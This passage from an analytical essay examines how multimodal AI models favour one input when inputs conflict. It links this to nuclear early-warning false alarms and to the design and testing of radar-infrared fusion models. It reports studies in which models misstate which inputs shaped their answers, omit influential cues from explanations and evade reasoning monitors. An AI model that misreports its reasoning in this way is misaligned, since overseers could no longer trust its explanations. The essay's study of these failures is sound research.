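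This explains the behavior but does not justify it, because the evidence terms measure how far an input moves the model rather than how reliable the input is. A clear but false statement can still move the model a long way. The additive rule also has the same weakness as averaging two branches, since neither input can rule out an answer on its own.

### Three-way conflicts in Tri-PvP

A photograph shows something, while a sentence makes a claim about it, so the two differ in more than modality. *Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) separates these differences in a test of models that take images, sound and text. A sample might combine a photograph of a dog, a recording of a cat and a sentence about a sheep, followed by a question about which animal is present. In other versions, the image is a picture of a written sentence, or the sound is a synthetic voice speaking one. The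 text is always a statement.

The researchers made 500 sets of three conflicting labels in each of four subjects: animals, emotions, environments and music. They presented every set in all four combinations of image and sound types, which gave 8,000 samples. The questions avoided words such as "see" and "hear" and offered no list of answers. Another model sorted the responses by the input they matched, and its decisions agreed with the researchers' on 97.1 percent of the 800 responses they checked.

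In the table, "no side" means the model pointed out the conflict, listed all three inputs without choosing, or declined to answer. The remaining responses matched two inputs or none.

| Model | Image, with photographs and recordings | Audio | Text | No side | Image, with statements only | No side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 56.2% | 3.2% | 24.8% | 8.6% | 24.0% | 55.7% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 59.1% | 5.9% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 43.9% | 13.6% |
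| Qwen3-Omni | 73.4% | 4.8% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 68.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 60.3% | 0.9% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 74.9% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.9% | 4.2% | 9.2% | 0.7% | 73.6% | 11.6% |

The Qwen2.5-Omni figures are averages over six input orders. The other models received the image first, then the audio and the text.

In Piao and colleagues' tests, the image was the most common choice in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and input type. This is compatible with Deng and colleagues' results if evidence strength matters as much as Barua and colleagues suggest. Deng's team paired photographs with detailed conflicting descriptions, while Piao's team paired a clear picture of a single subject with one short conflicting sentence.

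Piao and colleagues also report that most models favor photographs over pictures of sentences, but spoken statements over recorded sounds. The preference for speech is inconsistent across models. When the images were photographs, replacing recorded sounds with spoken statements raised the share of answers that followed the audio from 0.9 to 25.4 percent in Gemma 4 but lowered it from 4.2 to 2.0 percent in Gemini 3 Flash.

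Input order could reverse the result. When every input was a statement and the image came first and the text last, Gemma 4 followed the image 74.9 percent of the time and the text 5.1 percent. With the text first, then the image and the audio, it followed the image 17.1 percent of the time and the text 62.0 percent. Averaged over all six orders, it still followed the image most often, but results from a single order would have been misleading.

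The samples gave the models no reason to trust one input over another, so the best response was to report the conflict. With photographs and recordings, four of the five models avoided taking a side in fewer than 5 percent of cases. They usually answered without mentioning the conflict.

### Where the preference appears in the network

Piao and colleagues trained linear probes on the features in each layer of Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 4, taken just before the model began its answer. Each probe predicted whether the answer would follow a particular input. Most beat chance within the first two layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the probes came close to their final accuracy within the first few layers, and the image probe peaked at about 80 percent with photographs (chance was 50 percent). In Gemma 4, accuracy rose gradually and peaked in the middle-to-late layers. Gemma 4's audio probe stayed near chance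 with recorded sounds, which the model almost never followed.

The probe results don't show that the early layers determine which input the model follows. If a model follows images more often for animals than for emotions, for example, a probe could do better than chance just by detecting the subject.

*MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) instead tracked which answer was more probable at each layer. When models wrongly followed the text, the image's answer was more probable in the early and middle layers, and the text's answer became more probable only in the late layers. The models had therefore extracted the right answer from the image but didn't use it. The two findings are compatible, because early features could help predict an outcome that later layers produce.

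Piao and colleagues changed the final step by adjusting Gemma 4's word probabilities to favor what it would have written from the audio alone, but this helped only partly. With statements only, the share of answers that followed the image fell from 74.9 to 38.8 percent, and the share that took no side rose from 7.2 to 38.6 percent. With photographs and recordings, the share that took no side rose only from 2.0 to 5.0 percent, while the share that followed the text rose from 25.1 to 34.0 percent.

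### Stated and actual use of inputs

These models can explain their answers, so a user might ask which inputs mattered. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, compared such statements with behavior in ten models. They gave a model one of two inputs and asked what it would answer if it also had the other. Then they supplied both and checked the prediction. The table gives the median share of answers that the models predicted would change and the share that did.

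| Task | Two inputs | Predicted to change | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | Plot summary, poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Function parity | The same problem as text and as an image | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Network flow | The same problem as text and as an image | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions | Two sets of three camera views | 1.8% | 28.7% |

The actual share of answers that changed was higher than predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and in the other two no answers changed. Part of the gap came from a sentence in the prompt stating that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. In two models, removing that sentence raised the median prediction for films from 10.3 to 32.0 percent, which was still far too low.

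The models also misdescribed answers they had given with both inputs. For films, their statements implied that neither input alone would have produced the same answer in 14.3 percent of cases, but tests with each input alone showed that the figure was 38.0 percent. The models therefore tended to describe one input as enough when the answer had depended on both.

The driving task gave a more favorable result. When a model's statement credited just one set of cameras, that set contained the evidence 97.3 percent of the time. When testing each set alone pointed to just one set, that set contained the evidence 86.9 percent of the time. But a model may correctly identify which cameras captured the evidence without having based its answer on that evidence. The task also had only 55 questions.

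Explanations can also mention one influence and omit another. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (November 2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour of a shape in 50 scenes where it had previously answered correctly. When marks in the image pointed to a wrong option, the model made 44 errors, and in 40 of them its explanation didn't mention the marks. Adding a text hint for the same wrong option raised the errors to 49, but only six of the explanations mentioned neither cue. Another 35 mentioned only the text, although the marks alone had been enough to cause most of the errors.

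Longer reasoning doesn't solve this. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave models mathematics problems contained entirely in an image, plus a text hint with a wrong answer. A second model read the written reasoning. If told that there might be a hint, it could often detect the hint's influence on models trained to reason at length. It did worse when asked only whether the answer came from the text or the image, because the reasoning often included the hint in what looked like an interpretation of the image.

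A model can use its inputs differently when explaining an answer than when giving it. Parcalabescu and Frank measured how much each part of the input affected the output of four models. Text contributed more than images in every task, but images contributed significantly more to the explanations than to the answers. An explanation full of visual detail could therefore make an answer seem to depend more on the image than it did.

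### Differences from a sensor classifier

Developers build most of these models around a language model that has already been trained on a very large amount of text. Deng and colleagues suggest that this text-heavy training causes the preference for text. Further training on examples with true, false and irrelevant text reduced the preference. A radar-infrared classifier doesn't start with this training, so these studies don't show which sensor it would rely on more.

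Text also differs from sensor readings because it can contain instructions, and a model trained to be helpful may have learned to accept what a user writes. A classifier with a fixed input position for each sensor wouldn't have the order effects found in Gemma 4, and it normally produces a score without an explanation.

The comparison would be much closer for a warning tool built on a large multimodal model. If the tool also took in written reports, as the Pentagon's planned threat-synthesis engine would, a mistaken report could outweigh sensor data, much as false descriptions outweighed photographs. If an alert included a statement that radar had confirmed the attack, officers would have no good reason to trust that statement unless tests had shown that contrary radar data could change the alert.

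## False alarms in which the sensors disagreed

Officers in real warning systems have also faced sensors that disagreed. In September 1983 Soviet infrared satellites reported American missiles that no radar detected. In January 1995 Russian radars detected a rocket off Norway that looked like a submarine-launched missile, while the satellites watching American missile fields reported no launches. By contrast, computers produced the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 while neither kind of sensor was reporting missiles.

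### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, an alarm went off at Serpukhov-15, the bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet warning satellites. The computer reported one missile launched from an American base, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command, told The Washington Post (*I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut*, 1999) that he decided in less than five minutes that the reports were false. He doubted them mainly because there were only five missiles, and he expected a real attack to be massive. He also knew that the satellite system was new and flawed.

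In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstructed the likely cause. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, so that a rising missile would appear against dark space. Reflected sunlight is normally weak at this angle because it has to cross a long stretch of absorbing air. That night, however, the satellite, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were in line, and high clouds could have reflected sunlight into the detector like a mirror. In *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, Podvig (2002) attributes the alarm to software that couldn't handle sun reflections properly, which is compatible with the earlier explanation.

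Petrov also took into account that the ground radars had detected nothing, but this was hardly evidence so early. By Forden and colleagues' figures, the satellites could give about 30 minutes of warning and the radars at most 15. Missiles from Montana would therefore have stayed below the radars' horizon for roughly the first 15 minutes, and Petrov made his decision about ten minutes before the radars could have detected them.

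Bayes' rule shows how much a silent sensor should count:

odds of attack after silence = odds before × P(silence | attack) / P(silence | no attack)

Five minutes after a reported launch, a radar would detect nothing whether or not there was an attack, so the ratio is 1 and the odds of an attack don't change. Suppose that after 20 minutes the radars would detect a real attack nine times out of ten and would rarely give false echoes. The ratio is then about 0.1, so detecting nothing cuts the odds to about a tenth of what they were.

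Gaps in radar coverage weaken the evidence further. According to *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003), the radar network of the time didn't cover approaches from the north and north-west. Soviet planners accepted this because some radars would still have detected a massive attack. They might have missed five missiles, so the lack of radar detections was weaker evidence against the five-missile attack Petrov's computer reported than against the massive attack he expected.

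Accounts of that night differ on what Petrov told his superiors. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) says he decided not to report the launches, but also says he telephoned army headquarters to report a malfunction. In The Washington Post's account, the system had already alerted the general staff automatically. Petrov told the BBC that his instructions were to decide from the computer's readouts, and that the operators who had registered no missiles were only a support service. If so, the procedure at his post didn't require radar confirmation. He said he was sure the alarm was false only 23 minutes later, when nothing had happened. By then the radars should have had several minutes to detect a real attack.

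Afterwards, Soviet engineers rewrote the program that filtered out reflections. From 1984 they also kept a satellite in geostationary orbit, where it could view the missile fields from a different angle. Sunlight is unlikely to dazzle sensors at both angles at once, so this was a sensible fix for the 1983 fault. But the geostationary satellite also relied on infrared, so it could not check a warning by a different physical principle.

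### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

Shortly before sunrise on January 25, 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radars detected it but could not distinguish it from an American Trident missile. Forden and colleagues compared the two stage by stage. The rocket's first two stages fell away below the radar horizon. The third also burned out below the horizon, but its momentum carried it into view, where it trailed the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage then climbed at about the speed and height of a Trident's second stage, and the rocket shed its nosecone at about the point where a Trident would.

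The rocket was heading away from Russia, but it crossed the path that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow. A high-altitude nuclear explosion on that path could blind the radars before a larger attack.

Russia's satellites could check only part of this theory. They had the American missile fields in view that morning and detected no launches, which was strong evidence that no larger land-based attack was under way. But these first-generation satellites could not detect missiles launched from the sea, so they provided no evidence against a single Trident launch. Forden and colleagues think the lack of launches from the missile fields probably persuaded Russian leaders that the rocket was not the start of an attack, since a blinding shot makes little sense if nothing follows it.

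Continued radar tracking resolved the remaining doubt. The Russians reportedly followed the rocket for roughly ten minutes, until it neared its highest point, before ending the alert. A real Trident fired from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after radar detection, so the check took about as long as the whole warning time for such an attack.

Better satellites might not have exposed the mistake. The Black Brant was a real rocket with a hot plume, and American infrared satellites reportedly detected every Scud missile that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. If Russia had had similar coverage of the Norwegian Sea, both sensors would probably have detected the rocket, even though it wasn't a weapon. Two sensors can confirm a launch, but a good track is needed to show where the rocket is going. American officers faced a similar problem in March 1980. *Threat Assessment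 Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), a report to the White House, describes how they detected real launches near the Kurile Islands, with one missile's possible paths including Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

Sources also disagree about the 1995 rocket's trajectory and whether Russia received advance notice of the launch. PBS Frontline's *a close call* says the trajectory seemed to lead towards Moscow, contrary to Forden and colleagues' account. The Nuclear Museum says that Norway sent its usual notice in December but that the notice never reached Russian officials, while a Russian military newspaper wrote in 2014 that Russia had received it in time.

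Accounts differ most on how far the alarm went, and Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects several of them. President Yeltsin said he had used his "nuclear briefcase" for the first time and followed the rocket's path with his generals. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Podvig told Russia Matters that the alarm probably stopped at the command center of the warning forces, and that officials may well have staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day. He rated the danger at 3 out of 10. Podvig's view seems more plausible because Russian procedure, as he describes it, was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory before launching.

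### What a one-sensor model would have reported

No trained fusion model was used in either event, so the table is a thought experiment about what one would have reported. It assumes a model that receives both kinds of data but in effect follows only one, and it compares the two false alarms with real attacks on the same countries.

| Event | Model that follows infrared | Model that follows radar |
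|---|---|---|
| 1983 false alarm | Attack | No attack |
| Real land-based attack in 1983, first minutes | Attack | No attack |
| 1995 false alarm | No attack | Attack |
| Real Trident launch from the Norwegian Sea in 1995 | No attack | Attack |

In each false alarm, one of the models gives the right answer, but it would have given the same answer in a real attack. In 1983, the radar model is right because it can't yet detect anything. In 1995, the infrared model correctly detects no launch from the American missile fields, but it can't detect one from the sea.

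In 1983, the Soviet computer did issue an alert from infrared satellite data alone, and it rated the alert's reliability as "highest", according to the BBC. A trained model might have learned to recognize sunlight on clouds, but it would have needed examples, and the system had been in full service for only about a year. Forden and colleagues consider it nearly certain that the radar computers in the 1995 incident were programmed to raise an alarm at what they detected.

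Besides the sensor readings, a sound model would need information about horizons, orbits and broken equipment to determine what each sensor could have detected at each moment. If the model received the same input from a failed satellite as from a working one that detected no missiles, it would treat the failure as evidence that there was no attack.

This was a practical problem for Russia in the years after 1995. The warning radar at Skrunda in Latvia, which covered the North Atlantic, closed in August 1998. Podvig estimates that the satellites didn't cover the American missile fields for almost five hours a day during much of 1999. A fire at the control center in May 2001 left Russia with no satellite warning for almost four months, during which it couldn't have checked a radar alarm against infrared data.

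Forden, Podvig and Postol concluded in 2000 that such gaps might have made accidental war more likely than ever. In 2002 and 2003, writing alone, Podvig thought that unlikely, because Soviet and Russian commanders had never relied on the system to launch their missiles before incoming ones struck. On either view, the gaps made a warning harder to check.

### American alarms that began in computers

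On November 9, 1979, NORAD displays showed a Soviet attack with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter, in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), that a test scenario had entered the live warning display. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. The Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, received some sensor data directly. Officers there noticed the conflict within a minute and judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

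That was still long enough for ten fighters and the president's airborne command post to take off, as the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts. The scenario came from software that engineers were using to test the computers, so the common story that someone loaded the wrong training tape is too simple. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that they couldn't reproduce exactly how the scenario had reached the display.

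The next alarms came from a faulty part. NORAD's computers constantly sent the other command centers a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally a row of zeros. In May and June 1980, a small computer put random 2s into it. On June 3, SAC's display showed two missiles, then 200, and later 2,020. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's memos to Carter, says that duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start because the same displays showed no detections by any sensor.

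Even so, the alarm lasted more than half an hour. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs it from declassified documents. Two minutes after the first false number, SAC ordered bomber crews to start their engines. A minute later, NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything. Yet 24 minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level threat conference, which led Pacific Command to launch its own airborne command post. NORAD issued its formal "no" after 29 minutes. Despite the early sensor report, officers followed their checklists and continued to give weight to the display.

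The same article considers what would have happened if AI had produced an assessment in place of the false numbers. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the software had reached its result. In 1980, officers could at least compare a number with sensors that had detected nothing. They could check a model's score this way only if they still had the separate sensor data.

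These alarms don't show what happens when a model relies on one sensor, because neither sensor detected an attack. A model fed directly by the sensors would have reported no attack, whichever one it relied on, but a faulty computer could still have corrupted the model's report on the way to the command centers. If a test scenario had entered the model's inputs as simulated infrared and radar data, both inputs would have shown an attack, and even a model that required them to agree would have reported one.

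### What so few cases can show

The events of 1983 and 1995 show that either sensor can falsely indicate an attack while the other doesn't. Radar had also caused a false alarm in 1960, when a new American warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and the system reported a missile attack. A model that had learned to trust one sensor would have been wrong in some of these cases, whichever sensor it trusted.

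The known cases can't show how often sensors disagree in false alarms. A Senate report cited in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* counted 1,500 to 2,000 missile display conferences a year in 1979 and 1980, all of them set off by real physical signals. Officers judged fewer than 100 a year to be potentially threatening. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many signals came from one sensor when the other should also have detected something, and the report's figures don't include that number. The known cases are also a skewed sample. Petrov's case became famous because he gave interviews, and Yeltsin publicized the Norwegian rocket incident himself.

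The Petrov and 1995 cases also don't prove that a two-sensor rule prevented a war. Petrov relied mainly on the small number of missiles reported, and in 1995 the rocket's track mattered at least as much as the lack of a satellite warning. The American alarms are better evidence for giving officers access to each sensor's data separately, although in those cases the sensors agreed with each other and contradicted a computer.

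### China's checks as of 2026

China is now building the kind of system that produced these alarms. The US Defense Department assessed in December 2025 that China's satellites and radars would let it launch a counterstrike before incoming missiles explode. Richter and Tom conclude that this posture probably lacks a two-sensor safeguard.

They rely partly on what Chinese military writers emphasize. The 2020 edition of a leading Chinese strategy textbook stresses rapid response and hardly mentions false alarms. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missing a real attack. More recently, a Chinese military university praised an official for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Chinese researchers study false alarms in infrared satellites, but mostly propose technical ways to suppress them rather than rules about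 who must confirm a warning.

Some evidence suggests that China is cautious about automating nuclear decisions. A 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation, and in 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement commits China to confirming a warning with a second sensor.

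Richter and Tom say they would change their assessment if they found that China used fused outputs only as advice, or that its leaders were openly discussing false alarms. They have found few signs of either. But China keeps its warning procedures secret, and a classified rule to treat fused outputs only as advice might not appear in journals or speeches. The lack of public evidence is therefore only a weak reason to think that China has no such rule.

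## Could a radar-infrared warning model decide on one sensor?

A model that receives both infrared and radar data could in effect decide on infrared alone, and its users might not notice. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Developers train the model jointly, with one measure of error for the whole network.
2. In nearly all the training cases, the two sensors point to the same answer.
3. One sensor is easier to learn from than the other.
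4. Nobody requires the model to give a separate verdict for each sensor.
5. The tests before deployment contain few cases in which the sensors disagree.

Premises 1 to 3 explain how a model could come to neglect one sensor, and premises 4 and 5 explain why this could go unnoticed. No public source establishes any of them for an actual nuclear warning model, so the argument relies on evidence from other systems and on assumptions about how developers would probably work.

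### Joint training or separate processing

Hayes reports that the American system Strategic Command described in 2011 handles the sensors separately at first, with each sensor sending event data to a correlation center.

A new model might receive only these event reports, each of which is already close to a final judgment based on one sensor. This possibility is the best reason to doubt the first premise. Existing radar software would do the work of a radar encoder, so joint training couldn't leave that encoder undeveloped. The layers that combine the reports could still learn to give radar almost no weight if the reports always agreed in training, but engineers could quickly detect this by changing one report and checking the output.

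Developers have a reason to give a model more than summaries, though. The Pentagon wants its planned threat-synthesis engine to find hidden patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone", according to the solicitation that Peck quotes. Event reports omit much of the detail that might contain such patterns. Richter and Tom report that researchers in China linked to the Korla missile test complex have designed a multi-sensor system to make missile detection faster and more automated.

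Richter and Tom also note that fusion can maintain performance when a sensor fails. This is useful, but it conflicts with using one sensor to confirm the other, because a model that still warns when the radar is down must be able to warn on infrared alone. Developers might prepare the model for such failures by randomly withholding radar data during training. Unless the model also receives a signal that distinguishes a broken radar from a working one that detects nothing, this training would teach it to disregard the absence of a radar detection.

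### Training cases in which the sensors agree

Infrared recordings of real launches are plentiful. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles detected in an uneventful shift at Buckley Space Force Base, where crews operate the warning satellites. Most of those missiles presumably never come into view of a radar that watches the approaches to North America, so developers would have many infrared recordings with no matching radar data. The obvious solution is to simulate the missing radar data.

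Researchers have done this with other sensors. *Decision Level Fusion* (2018) combined a radar with a telescope to identify objects in space, but nobody had measured the same objects with both. The researchers therefore simulated the radar signals, generated extra telescope images from real ones, and matched each second of radar signal with two images of the same object. This was a sensible way to get paired data, but the pairs agree by design, so they would include cases where one sensor missed the object or reported a false one only if someone had added them.

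A full simulation of a missile attack would probably have the same limitation. One set of numbers, such as the launch site, the time and the missile's thrust, would determine both the infrared plume and the radar track. The two signals would differ only in their noise and in what each sensor can measure. Their redundancy would therefore be close to the level at which a network never learns the second input in the linear theory.

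Timing makes this worse because radar data arrive minutes after infrared. A model trained to warn early would see many examples correctly labeled "attack" that contain a plume and an empty radar screen. Later in the flight, the same combination would be evidence against an attack, but the model could learn this only from examples of false plumes where radar detected nothing by the time it would have detected a real missile. The training data would lack these discordant cases. This may be the most specific reason to expect a warning model to neglect radar, but it is an inference that nobody appears to have tested.

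### Which sensor is easier to learn from

A network that received finished radar tracks might learn radar first and neglect infrared. A track leads to a predicted impact point, and one simple rule based on that point may separate attacks from harmless launches. Infrared satellites can detect a rocket's bright plume before there is any radar track, but they also detect space launches and missile tests, so a plume by itself doesn't identify an attack.

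When Wu and colleagues gave a network two identical inputs, it still came to rely on one of them, so a warning model could neglect one sensor even if the two didn't differ. A difference would mainly make it easier to predict which sensor the model favors.

### Early fusion and longer training

Joining the inputs at the first layer (early fusion) would help in simple cases. In the linear theory, suppose the infrared input is always twice the radar input and the target is their sum. A late-fusion network learns a weight of 1.5 on infrared and zero on radar. An early-fusion network that starts from small weights learns 1.2 on infrared and 0.6 on radar, because both weights grow in proportion to their inputs' covariance with the target.

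The two networks differ when the sensors conflict. With infrared at 2 and radar at 1, both give the correct output of 3. If radar changes to −1, the true sum is 1. The late-fusion network still gives 3, while the early-fusion network gives 1.8 because it responds too little to radar. Rescaling the radar input to the same size as infrared would make the early-fusion output 0, which is too low. Without conflicting cases to learn from, the response to a conflict depends on the units the engineers chose.

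Real radar and infrared data also need different kinds of processing, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments early fusion sometimes failed completely when the inputs differed in this way. Longer training isn't reliable either. A late-fusion network won't learn to use a fully redundant sensor however long it trains, and with too little data it may overfit the first sensor before it learns the second.

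### Adding simulated conflicts

The most direct remedy is to include cases in the training data where the sensors disagree. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of how many would help. Suppose each sensor's reading is positive or negative equally often, the infrared signal is twice as large as the radar signal, and the target is their sum. If the sensors disagree in a fraction d of cases, their correlation is 1 − 2d.

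| Share of cases in which the sensors disagree | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Time to learn radar, relative to infrared | about 152 | 16.8 | 5 |

Raising the share of cases in which the sensors conflict from one in 200 to one in 20 would cut the relative delay to about a ninth. The exact numbers apply only to late-fusion linear networks, but it is encouraging that a fairly small share of conflicts could help so much. Balancing methods are a poor substitute for such cases, because they adjust how the encoders learn without showing the network what to do when the sensors disagree.

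However, the conflicts must be too difficult for the network to resolve from infrared alone. If simulated sunlight looks slightly different from a simulated plume, the network can learn to recognize the sunlight in the infrared image and continue to ignore radar. To make radar necessary, developers could pair infrared data from a real launch with radar data from a quiet sky and label the pair "no attack". The infrared data would be the same in this pair and the original, so the network would need radar to tell them apart.

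The designers also have to decide how often each kind of conflict occurs in the simulation. A plume without a radar track could be a false alarm or a real missile that the radar missed. If the simulation contains 99 such false alarms for each missed missile, the model will learn that a plume without a radar track means an attack 1 percent of the time. Nobody knows the true ratio for a nuclear attack, so the model's answer would largely reflect the designers' guess.

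### Official requirements and acceptance tests

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes two American commitments on AI in nuclear command. (Peter Hays, a former Pentagon space adviser, is not the Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute.) One is Congress's statement in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress named as safeguards the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, and positive human action in carrying out a president's decision. Two-sensor confirmation could arguably count as a safeguard too, but the quoted text doesn't mention it.

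General Cotton promised in 2025 to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" should cover the officers who assess a warning. But the promise doesn't require a separate score for each sensor, because an officer who receives a single fused score is still in the loop.

Existing practice may offer more protection. Under Space Operations Command's standard, infrared alone is already insufficient for unambiguous strategic warning. The protection depends on how officials would classify a report from a fused model. If they counted it as one source and still asked for radar confirmation, the model's neglect of one sensor would do limited harm. But if they counted it as two sources because two sensors fed the model, they could accept a report as meeting the standard when its evidence came from only one sensor.

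Hayes writes that Strategic Command's redacted measures for regional warning relate to criteria such as the time needed to obtain dual phenomenology. If software recorded that time when radar data reached the model, the measure could count a warning as confirmed even if the radar data did not support it. To measure confirmation, the software would have to record when radar data supported the warning.

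The solicitation that Peck quotes calls for contractors to show significant improvements in speed and accuracy over existing systems. A model could meet these requirements on a test set in which the sensors hardly ever disagree. Kim and colleagues examined 4,682 pairs of ordinary and thermal images from three standard test sets for pedestrian detectors and found none in which only the ordinary camera showed the pedestrian. The detectors later failed in that case. Military tests of nuclear warning software are secret and may well be stricter.

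### A worked example in log-odds

Confirmation and fusion can give different answers even when a model weights both sensors correctly. The odds of a real launch are the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there isn't. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, so they are 0 when both possibilities are equally likely. Bayes' rule then becomes addition:

log-odds after = log-odds before + infrared evidence + radar evidence

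Each sensor's evidence is the logarithm of P(data | launch) / P(data | no launch). Adding the radar and infrared values is correct if the sensors' errors are independent.

In this invented example, the log-odds of a launch before any data are −6, a probability of about one in 400, and the model warns when the total exceeds 0. A real launch gives +8 from each sensor, so each sensor's data are about 3,000 times as likely with a launch as without one. A false alarm gives +8 from infrared and −5 from radar. The table compares a full sum, a model that underweights radar by multiplying its evidence by 0.05, and a rule that requires more than +3 from each sensor. The last column changes the radar evidence to −1.

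| | Infrared +8, radar +8 | Infrared +8, radar −5 | Infrared +8, radar −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sum | 10, warning | −3, no warning | 1, warning |
| Radar weight of 0.05 | 2.4, warning | 1.75, warning | 1.95, warning |
| Each sensor above +3 | Warning | No warning | No warning |

All three models warn of the real launch, so a test with only such cases wouldn't tell them apart. Only the neglectful model also issues a warning for the false alarm. Its scores correspond to probabilities of 92 percent for the real launch and 85 percent for the false alarm, and an officer could hardly be expected to treat the two differently.

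Raising the neglectful model's threshold to 2, between the two scores, would not fix this, because small changes in the infrared evidence would outweigh radar's entire contribution. A real launch with infrared at +7 would score 1.4 and get no warning, while a false alarm with infrared at +9 would score 2.75 and get one.

With radar at −1, even the full sum produces a warning. If the numbers are right, the probability of a launch is 73 percent, above the chosen warning threshold of 50 percent. But the radar evidence is slightly against a launch, so a model can combine the two sensors correctly and warn without confirmation from radar.

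The difference is easiest to see by asking what radar reading would stop a warning when infrared is at +8:

- With the full sum, radar evidence of −2 or lower stops it.
- With the rule for each sensor, anything that isn't above +3 stops it.
- With the neglectful model, the evidence would have to be −40 or lower, which means data about 200 million billion times as likely without a launch as with one.

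Radar can still object under correct fusion if its evidence is strong enough. Neglect in effect removes that power too.

A confirmation rule that overrides the sum throws information away if each sensor's evidence is measured accurately. But requiring support from radar protects against errors in the infrared evidence, even when nobody knows their rate in advance. Suppose that sunlight gives the infrared sensor launch-like data in one of every thousand cases without a launch. Those data can then be at most 1,000 times as likely with a launch as without one, so the true infrared evidence is no more than 6.9. With radar at −1, the total is at most −0.1, which is too low for a warning. A model that had never seen such sunlight in training would still output +8 for the infrared evidence.

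Raising the warning threshold gives only part of that protection. With a threshold of 4, infrared at +8 couldn't trigger a warning alone, but infrared at +12 still could, even with radar at −1. Engineers could guarantee a form of confirmation within a fused score by also limiting the infrared contribution to +8, because any total above 4 would then require radar evidence of more than +2.

### Officers who see both displays

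An officer who can see the infrared and radar displays might notice that radar doesn't support the model's warning. Officers did something similar in 1979 and 1980, when they compared computer displays with the sensor data. This is a serious objection, but it depends on more than the officer having access to both displays.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, divides monitoring into whether people have the right information, whether they notice it, and whether they interpret it correctly. Separate radar and infrared displays address only the first. An officer under pressure may not notice a missing radar track among many signals. According to Saltini and colleagues, people verify automated outputs in the American system, but because time is short, software does much of the processing and flags the most urgent information. If that software puts a fused score at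 the top of the screen, officers may give the radar display little attention.

Interpreting the model's score is probably the hardest part. An officer who sees an empty radar screen beside a score of 92 percent could reasonably assume that the model has already taken the radar into account, perhaps because the missile is still below the horizon. The officer may also count the same evidence twice. In the example above, infrared raises the log-odds from −6 to +2. If the officer treats a warning from the model that neglects radar as confirmation by radar and adds another +8, the total becomes +10, the same as for a launch that both sensors detected.

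Operators are a better safeguard if they know which sensor supports a warning and whether the other could have contradicted it. Raw displays help them see which sensor supports the warning, but software should calculate what a distant radar could be expected to detect at a given minute.

### Tests with mismatched pairs

Developers can test for neglect by deliberately giving the model data that don't belong together. Three kinds of pair are useful:

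- infrared data from a launch, with data from a radar that has a clear view and detects nothing
- a radar track of an apparent missile, with data from a satellite that had a clear view of the launch area and detected nothing
- infrared data from one launch, with a radar track from a different launch that doesn't fit its place or time

A model that follows infrared fails on the first kind of pair but can pass on the second, and a model that follows radar does the reverse. The third kind tests whether the model checks that both sensors have detected the same missile, because a model could require evidence from each sensor and still treat two unrelated events as one confirmed attack. The test also needs matched pairs, because a model that never warned would pass on all three kinds of mismatch.

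Results from other models show why conflict needs to be tested in both directions. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) paired videos with the wrong sound. The models' accuracy held up fairly well on questions about the picture but fell sharply on questions about the sound. A test with only picture questions would have made the models look resistant to conflict.

Shuffling one sensor's data at a time can also test the two directions. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) did this with video and sound. Shuffling the video reduced accuracy much more than shuffling the sound, even on questions that were supposed to need both.

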